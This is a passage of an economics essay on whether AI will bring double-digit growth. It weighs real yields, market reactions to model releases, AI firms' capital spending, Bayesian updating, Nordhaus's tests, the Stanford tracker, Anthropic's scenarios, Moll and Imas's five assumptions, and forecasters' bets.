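Real rates have risen a good deal. The ten-year yield on inflation-protected Treasury bonds averaged 2.04 percent in May (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*) and was 2.95 percent on December 3 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). Its long-term average is 0.99 percent (YCharts, *10 Year Real Treasury Rate*). The 30-year real yield was about 2.7 percent in the spring, and the ordinary 30-year yield has since reached its highest level of the past year.

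With *ψ* equal to 1, the Ramsey relation predicts that the ten-year real yield would rise by as much as it has since May if investors raised the probability of ten years of 10 percent growth from zero to about 16 percent. This calculation attributes the whole increase to AI, but there are other good explanations.

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for the rise in long-term yields. In November, *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026) added a test. AI shares had fallen after the midterm elections as investors worried about tighter rules for data centers. Brooks argued that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have fallen too, but the implied yield for the ten years starting in 2036 did not. The test uses only one week of data. Investors may also have expected the rules to delay AI by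 a few years, which would hardly change their growth forecasts for the late 2030s and 2040s.

Several central bankers see an effect from AI. At a meeting in Bangkok in October, Martins Kazaks of the European Central Bank called AI investment one of the key reasons for the higher cost of capital, according to 凤凰网's *全球疯狂押注AI，一个意想不到的代价出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. But this mechanism differs from the Ramsey relation, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centers can raise interest rates even if nobody else expects to become richer.

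In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimated that the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, rose by about 1 percentage point between 2020 and 2025. They then added up the changes in their estimates over three-day windows around different kinds of news. Fiscal news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Around major AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, and their data end before the 2026 increase.

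### How markets react to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the most detailed study of these reactions. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term Treasury yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-protected yields also fell.

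They compared the falls with movements around thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates. After correcting for testing many maturities, they found that movements as large as those within 15 trading days of a release would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time. With a 30-day window, the figure was 13 percent, so the evidence that the falls last is weaker. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their predicted date for general AI. The S&P 500 and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed no clear reaction.

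Investors evidently pay attention to AI progress, but yields move in the opposite direction to what Chow and colleagues predict. In the simplest model, the average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or a world without scarcity, by 0.098 points. The growth interpretation is hard to believe because thirty such cuts would add up to about 1.5 points, most of the economy's normal growth rate.

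Unequal gains could explain the pattern without lower growth expectations. In Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This would fit that explanation if investors expected open models to spread the gains more widely. Howard Kung and coauthors suggest instead, in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that lower yields need not mean lower growth forecasts, because AI growth would bring in tax revenue and make government debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which somewhat weakens this second explanation.

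Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate investors use to discount them. A greater risk of catastrophe lowers share values. AI shares can also rise only because investors expect AI companies to take profits from other firms.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' spending shows what they expect more reliably than a forecast does, because they lose money if they are wrong. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

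| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms' capital spending, in billions | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that spending in 2022 just replaced what wore out. The firms then started with $620 billion of AI capital (155 divided by 0.25). They also assume that the firms earn just enough on new equipment to cover its cost, and that the ideal amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity. Spending from 2024 to 2027, $2,452 billion in total, has to enlarge the stock and replace the wear on it. The required rise in productivity is

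(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

The AI sector produced about 3 percent of output before the boom, so making it 2.7 times as productive, with a matching increase in capital, adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. The last column spreads the gain over the seven years from 2024.

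| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 19.7% | 2.6 points |
| Two | 25% | 58.2% | 6.8 points |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. The other two depend on the 50 percent chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. So the investment data imply an extra 0.8 points of growth a year, which is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate for TFP but far below double-digit growth. That estimate relies on a 2027 spending figure, for which no company had issued guidance. If spending in 2027 matched the 2026 forecast, the gain would be a little over 4 percent.

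Spending has since run ahead of their forecast of $690 billion in 2026 for the four firms other than Oracle. By late October, the four firms' guidance totaled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The firms spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

The model also shows how heavy investment could coexist with moderate interest rates. In the long run, expected growth reaches about 7 percent a year, but growth comes in rare, unpredictable jumps. Investors save more in case the jumps don't come, so the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points.

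### What a mistaken boom would look like

The calculation reveals what managers believe, but Wachter and Wachter describe two ways it could mislead. Managers may all be too optimistic, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or companies may be racing for a market that only one or two can win, so that each company's spending is reasonable given its own hopes but the total is too high. Wachter and Wachter try to allow for this second possibility by treating each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required rise in productivity is still twofold for Amazon and sixfold for Oracle. But if most of the firms failed, much less equipment would remain in use and GDP would gain less.

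At first, a mistaken boom would look like a justified one, because data center construction adds to GDP either way. The difference would appear in how much customers pay. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15 percent return, so every $100 of AI equipment has to bring in $40 a year after running costs, $25 to replace what wears out and $15 for investors. Once the capital stock has grown 2.7-fold, to about $1.7 trillion, it has to bring in roughly $670 billion a year. If it brought in half that, firms could not afford to replace their equipment as it wore out.

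Share prices would then fall, the most indebted companies might miss interest payments, and investment would shrink, which would reduce GDP growth. Companies could still find customers for unused cable years later, but AI chips lose value too quickly for that.

### Market movements that would impress a skeptic

A spending boom alone should not persuade an economist who distrusts AI companies' forecasts, because the people who make the forecasts also decide much of the spending. Stronger evidence would be AI companies' income from customers outside the industry keeping up with their equipment costs. That would show that these customers find AI worth the price, though it could still be consistent with a moderate acceleration.

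Interest rates would be stronger evidence that investors expect double-digit growth if long-term real yields rose by several more percentage points. The increase would have to occur in countries with sound public finances as well as in heavily indebted ones, or deficits could explain it. Yields would also have to rise on news of better AI and fall on news of setbacks, reversing the pattern that Andrews and Farboodi found. If real yields stayed near 3 percent while AI kept improving, a skeptic could reasonably infer that most investors did not expect widely shared explosive growth, but not that they expected no acceleration at all.

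Investment outside AI would help show whether companies expect much faster growth, since a company that expected its customers to be several times richer in ten years would want to build factories, hotels and shops for them. So far there is little sign of this. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026) shows that AI-related investment has kept growing despite high interest rates, while other business investment is below its recent peak. This does not prove that companies outside AI expect slow growth, because high rates may be holding back their plans. But if their investment rose broadly at today's rates, the rise would be hard to attribute to enthusiasm within the AI industry.

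## Which findings would change each side's view

Heavy spending on data centers, higher real yields and a falling labor share each fit several accounts of what AI is doing to the economy. A finding has to be more likely under one account than another to change someone's forecast.

### How far one finding should move a forecast

All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. An economist thinks there is a 5 percent chance of double-digit growth by 2040. She thinks the chance that robots will rewire old buildings more cheaply than electricians by 2032 is 60 percent if that growth is coming and 10 percent if it isn't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 50 have double-digit growth, and the robots arrive in 30 of those and in 95 of the other 950. If the robots do arrive, her probability of double-digit growth should rise to 30 out of 125, or 24 percent.

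Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if double-digit growth is coming / chance if it is not)

Her old odds of double-digit growth are 1 to 19. The finding is six times as likely if that growth is coming as if it isn't, so her new odds are 6 to 19.

Now suppose she thinks AI has a 95 percent chance of proving another famous theorem next year if double-digit growth is coming, and a 90 percent chance if it is not. The proof, however brilliant, should raise her estimate of the chance of double-digit growth from 5 percent to only 5.3 percent. The table adds an optimist who starts at 60 percent and agrees with her about how likely each finding is in either case.

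| Finding | Chance if double-digit growth is coming | Chance if it is not | Economist, from 5% | Optimist, from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap rewiring robots by 2032 | 60% | 10% | 24% | 90% |
| No such robots by 2032 | 40% | 90% | 2.3% | 40% |
| Another famous proof | 95% | 90% | 5.3% | 61% |
| No famous proof | 5% | 10% | 2.6% | 43% |

Anyone who would raise their growth forecast if the robots arrived by 2032 has to lower it if they haven't arrived by then. An optimist can't dismiss their absence as a mere delay.

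The two people are still far apart after the robots arrive, at 24 and 90 percent. A second finding of the same strength would bring them to 65 and 98 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. A fall in electricians' pay would not be independent, because cheap robots would cause it.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps may stay far apart, even when they have an incentive to agree, because they start with different beliefs. The historical record can support either starting point. Someone who relies on the past 150 years of steady growth, rather than the 10,000 years that Davidson considers, will start with a low probability of acceleration and need several strong findings to abandon it.

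### Nordhaus's six tests

In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", after which improvements in computing and AI would spread through the economy and growth would rise rapidly. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, lists the six tests he proposed.

| Test | Why it might signal an explosion |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labor | Growth would no longer depend on the number of workers |
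| Productivity growth rises | Faster growth would show up here directly |
| Capital's share of income rises | Machines would be earning what workers used to earn |
| Capital grows faster than output | Firms would be accumulating machines to replace labor |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | The most rapidly improving machines would be taking over |
| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | The published figures would understate the change |

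Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that the singularity was "not near". Two of his tests are hard to interpret even with good data. One is whether capital substitutes easily for labor. On most estimates it does not, but fast enough automation could still bring double-digit growth, so failing this test is only weak evidence against such growth.

The ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. The Stanford researchers argue that it would fall in a full explosion, because each machine would produce ever more. That fits the growth formula for a fully automated economy, in which a lower ratio means faster growth. In the early stages, though, firms build machines before the extra output arrives. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, by 2030 capital is 56 percent above its path without AI and GDP is 32 percent above, so the ratio is 18 percent higher. Nordhaus's test may therefore apply to the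 start of an explosion, while the Stanford argument applies to its later stages.

### The Stanford tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of public indicators of AI's economic effects. One part, now called the Transformation Tracker, covers 12 series. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests, drops the capital-output ratio and two others that are hard to measure, and adds series such as real interest rates and energy use.

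For each series, the researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate the series as if its trend had gone flat in 2010, and compare the latest one-year average with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as contradictory evidence, and anything else as neutral. The ratings are from July 1, 2026.

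| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing's share of equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP and labor productivity; total energy use; two measures of how much human work remains in supply chains |
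| Contradictory | None |

If every trend had gone flat in 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 series would fall in the top two categories by chance, but six do. With 12 independent series, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time, but these series overlap a good deal. Three of the six measure the growing importance of software, computers and research.

The ratings also exaggerate recent change. The lab describes both series with strong ratings as continuing their historical upward trends. The comparison assumes that those trends stopped in 2010, so a series can get a strong rating even if its trend didn't change when generative AI arrived. The researchers chose this comparison deliberately because they count a trend's continuing as evidence. But a skeptic who expects the old trends to continue would predict the same readings, so these two series should hardly change the skeptic's mind.

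The tracker estimates how unusual the data would be if nothing had happened. Applying Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the same data if explosive growth were coming, which the tracker does not estimate.

The two supply chain measures deserve more attention than they get. The first estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to owners of capital, counting payments to every supplier along the chain. The second is the highest such share in any industry. If the electronics share reached 100 percent, machines would be making electronics, including the parts for more machines, without human labor, which is close to the self-expanding machine workforce in the optimists' models. The electronics share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Skeptics would find a sustained rise in both much harder to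 explain than another increase in software's share of capital, although higher profit margins could cause some of the rise.

The June version of *Tracking the economic singularity* had the same ratings, except that it rated real interest rates as neutral. The ten-year real yield has risen further since July, so the rating for real interest rates could be higher now. In both versions, the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

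### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios are more useful for distinguishing the two sides because they give values for several statistics at once. The table shows each scenario's values at the start of 2030. The wage figures compare pay with what it would have been without AI. "Cognitive" jobs are management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers.

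| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
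| Wages in other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Growth in the extreme scenario is just fast enough for William MacAskill to win his bet with Benjamin Moll.

As in Acemoglu's formula, the size of the gain depends on how much work people do with AI and how much each use saves. Other inputs determine who benefits. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI replaces the worker in 50, 75 or 90 percent of the work it does, depending on the scenario, and assists a worker in the rest. For every 100 tasks that AI automates, they assume that 50, 25 or no new ones appear for people. They also assume that displaced office workers find it harder to enter other occupations in the faster scenarios.

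Extra research contributes almost nothing by 2030. In the extreme scenario, higher GDP pays for about a third more research, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Even if research stayed that much higher forever, the stock would eventually rise by only about 10 percent, and this would take decades.

The model also has no link from research to better AI, and Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a likely lower bound. Any acceleration from AI improving itself is already part of the assumptions about how fast AI's abilities grow. Evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would therefore make the extreme scenario's inputs more plausible, even though the model's research equation would barely reflect it.

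Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the scenarios' public website, lists outside economists' criticisms that the model does not yet address. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so the extreme scenario reaches 15 percent growth without machines taking over more physical work.

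### Which of the scenarios' figures are most useful

Some of these figures depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. The main version assumes that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what capital earns. The next table shows how the figures change as that response varies from 1 percent to unlimited.

| By 2030 | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
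| GDP relative to no AI | +6.4% to +10.0% | +21.3% to +43.3% |
| Average wage relative to no AI | −1.6% to +5.6% | −9.2% to +30.1% |
| Labor share of income | 55.1% to 57.0% | 41.2% to 49.1% |

An average wage 3 percent above its path without AI would fit either scenario. The labor share is a better way to tell them apart, because its ranges in the two scenarios are far apart. Economists would still need to check whether a change in the labor share had other causes, such as market power, which the model leaves out.

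An economist who tracked only pay or only unemployment among workers in cognitive jobs could miss an enormous shock. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjust immediately, these workers' pay ends up 42 percent below its path without AI, but their unemployment rate is only 2.6 percent. If wages adjust very slowly, their unemployment rate is 24 percent, but their pay is 3 percent above that path.

Almost all the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. They start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and AI's reach and use then follow S-shaped curves, which rise slowly before steepening. The curves imply the following shares of paid work done with AI.

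| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, measurement error could easily hide the differences between the scenarios. By the start of 2028, the share in the extreme scenario is more than three times the share in the modest one. The mid-2026 estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, but a survey that used the same method every year would still show whether the share had risen fivefold in 18 months or by about half. Growth in this share is probably the earliest good test of the scenarios. The share of work hours spent using generative AI barely changed in the year to August 2026, which best fits the modest scenario, although this measure can miss work that agents do alone.

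If AI's share of work stays near the model's modest path, the optimists have overestimated AI's abilities or how fast people adopt it. If the share follows the extreme path but GDP growth stays near 3 percent, they have overestimated how much AI's work raises growth.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults in August 2026 what they expected AI to do. Among the 3,259 who answered all the relevant questions, the median answers imply GDP growth of 5.3 percent by 2030, and a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply about 10 percent or more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public directly for growth forecasts, the median forecast for the late 2040s was 2.8 percent. The groups and dates differ, but the gap suggests that people do not work out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or that the model overestimates the growth those beliefs imply.

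### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In a September 2026 article, Moll and Imas responded to several forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner had written that annual growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, although two doublings in a decade would require only about 15 percent a year.

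They agree that standard growth theory allows all of this, and that putting a few harmless-looking numbers into an ordinary textbook model can make it predict explosive growth. But they argue that such predictions rely on five assumptions that are unlikely to all hold at once in the next 10 to 15 years. The table pairs each assumption with observations that could test it. The 7 percent figure comes from Jones and Tonetti's framework.

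| Assumption | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates work quickly across the whole economy | Machines take over about 7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, including in care and construction | Rapid gains in software and writing, but little change elsewhere |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI produces | Spending shifts toward goods and services that need no human work | Spending shifts toward human services, land and energy as their prices rise |
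| Customers buy the output and firms invest to produce it | Investment rises broadly and factories stay busy | High unemployment, falling inflation and idle equipment |
| AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value | Losses stay small and firms give AI agents more access | Large lasting losses, or firms disconnect their agents |
| AI automates research and technology improves explosively | Research productivity stops falling and TFP accelerates outside computing | More code and papers, but new products arrive no faster |

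Imas and other coauthors divide the first assumption further. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds*, they argue that the timing of AI's effects depends on when AI becomes competent at individual tasks and when it can coordinate work within firms. Benchmarks mostly test the first ability. A sign of the second would be agents that carry a project through several departments without a person handing it off.

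All five conditions must hold, and the chance of that depends on how likely each one is. If they were independent and each had a probability of 80 percent, the chance that all five hold would be 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it would be 3 percent. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent. AI that could automate physical work across the economy could probably automate much of research too, which makes the combination more likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

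The assumption about research may not be necessary, since Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth from cheap machine workers alone. Disappointing research gains would remove one route to double-digit growth, but optimists could reasonably point to the other. The first two assumptions are harder to drop. If machines took over tasks slowly, or if people spent most of their new income on things machines could not supply, neither route would lead to double-digit growth within 15 years.

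Moll and Imas suggest that people with high forecasts may be generalizing from their own surroundings, believing what they want to be true, or being misled by elegant mathematics. Any of these could be right, but economists who have watched growth stay near 2 percent all their lives could also be generalizing from experience. Evidence about the five assumptions is a better way to choose between the forecasts.

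### Whether anyone will buy the output

The worry behind the third assumption is old. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, a post on Imas's blog, quotes the writer Martin Ford's argument that the people who depend on jobs for income are the same people who buy the products, so an economy built on mass markets would eventually decline if machines took the jobs.

Every dollar of output is income for somebody, so lower wages don't necessarily leave goods unsold. The danger is that owners of capital save much more of their income than workers do. Suppose workers spend 95 cents of each dollar they earn and owners spend 40. Without AI, for every $100 of output, workers receive $60 and owners $40. Together they spend $73, and investment has to use the other $27. In the extreme scenario, output rises to about $132, but workers still receive about $60, while owners receive $72. Consumption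 rises to about $86, so investment has to use the other $46, or 35 percent of output.

Firms may willingly invest that much if they expect rapid growth, but if they doubt that customers will appear, sales fall short and they cut production, even though the machines could make more. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model. The omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where 12 percent of the workforce is unemployed.

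Weak links, such as too few electricians or power plants, push up the prices of whatever is scarce, while weak demand pushes down inflation and interest rates and leaves equipment idle. In 2026, inflation and real interest rates have both been high, so weak demand is not what is holding growth down now. If signs of weak demand did appear, the clearest test would be what happened when the government sent money to households. A quick rise in output without much inflation would show that demand had been the constraint.

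Optimists should lower their growth forecasts if they see signs of such a shortage, at least until governments respond. The shortage would not support the skeptics' argument about weak links, because the machines could have produced the goods.

### Whether cyberattacks could cancel the gains

*Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bridgewater is managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing cyberattack within a year. It also reports that the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first use by attackers has fallen from a month to 11 days. Attacks on flaws that defenders did not know about have roughly doubled since capable open models came out.

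Even frequent attacks would have to do lasting damage to keep average growth below 10 percent. Suppose the economy would otherwise grow by 12 percent a year, and Bridgewater's one-in-three chance of an attack applied every year. Each attack would then have to reduce output permanently by at least 6 percent, or about $1.8 trillion a year in today's US economy. A shutdown that lasted a few weeks and let firms catch up afterward would not reduce output permanently, though it could lower measured growth for a year.

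The response to attacks could cost more than the attacks themselves. If banks and hospitals stopped letting AI agents into their systems, AI would spread more slowly however capable it was. Useful evidence would include how much output firms permanently lose after a major attack and how much access they give AI agents a year later. A severe attack by AI could lead an optimist to raise their forecast of AI's capabilities but lower their forecast of its economic benefits.

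### Conditions for people on both sides

The table separates conditions people have stated from those their models or forecasts imply. A bet counts as a stated condition because both sides agreed on what would prove them wrong. The longest-running bet appears in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Matthew Barnett thinks there is a decent chance that general AI will greatly speed up growth by 2043, while Ted Sanders thinks the chance is very small. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use in any year before 2043 exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent.

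| Person | What should change their growth forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | Up, if AI applications raise productivity and complex organizations adopt them | Stated in a Clark Center poll, no number |
| Daron Acemoglu | Up tenfold, if AI does about 24 percent of all work and halves its labor cost | Implied by his formula |
| Jones and Tonetti | Up, if machines take over at least 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year across the economy | Implied by their model |
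| Moll and Imas | Up, if all five assumptions hold | Stated as a list, no numbers |
| Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | Up, if real GDP per person rises 15 percent above its earlier peak within a year by the end of 2033 | Stated in a bet |
| Ted Sanders | Up, if world output or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent by 2043 | Stated in a bet |
| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen | Down, if US growth does not reach that 15 percent by the end of 2033 | Stated in a bet |
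| Matthew Barnett | Down, if neither world output nor energy use makes that 30 percent jump by 2043 | Stated in a bet |
| Elon Musk | Down, if growth is still below 10 percent 18 months after he forecast double digits within 12 to 18 months | Implied by his forecast |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Down, if a machine worker, including its body, still costs far more than $15,000 | Implied by their model |
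| Potlogea and Ho | Down, if AI does 30 percent of useful tasks and growth is nowhere near 20 percent | Implied by their model |

None of these people appears to have said what reading of the capital share, adjusted productivity or AI's share of work would change their forecast before the bets settle. In the forecasts that Moll and Imas quote, Amodei and Aschenbrenner say only what growth could be, so slow growth would not strictly contradict them. Acemoglu's stated condition is also hard to test, because some AI applications already raise productivity in some firms, and without a number nobody can tell whether they have met it.

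Optimists should lower their forecasts with each year that passes without an acceleration. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance that double-digit growth begins between 2027 and 2036, with each year equally likely. If it has not begun by the end of 2031, half of that 60 percent has been ruled out, and the probability that it begins by 2036 should fall to 43 percent. If it has not begun by the end of 2034, the probability should be 23 percent. Someone who thinks it will most likely begin after 2034 can keep a higher forecast for longer, but needs to state that timing now.
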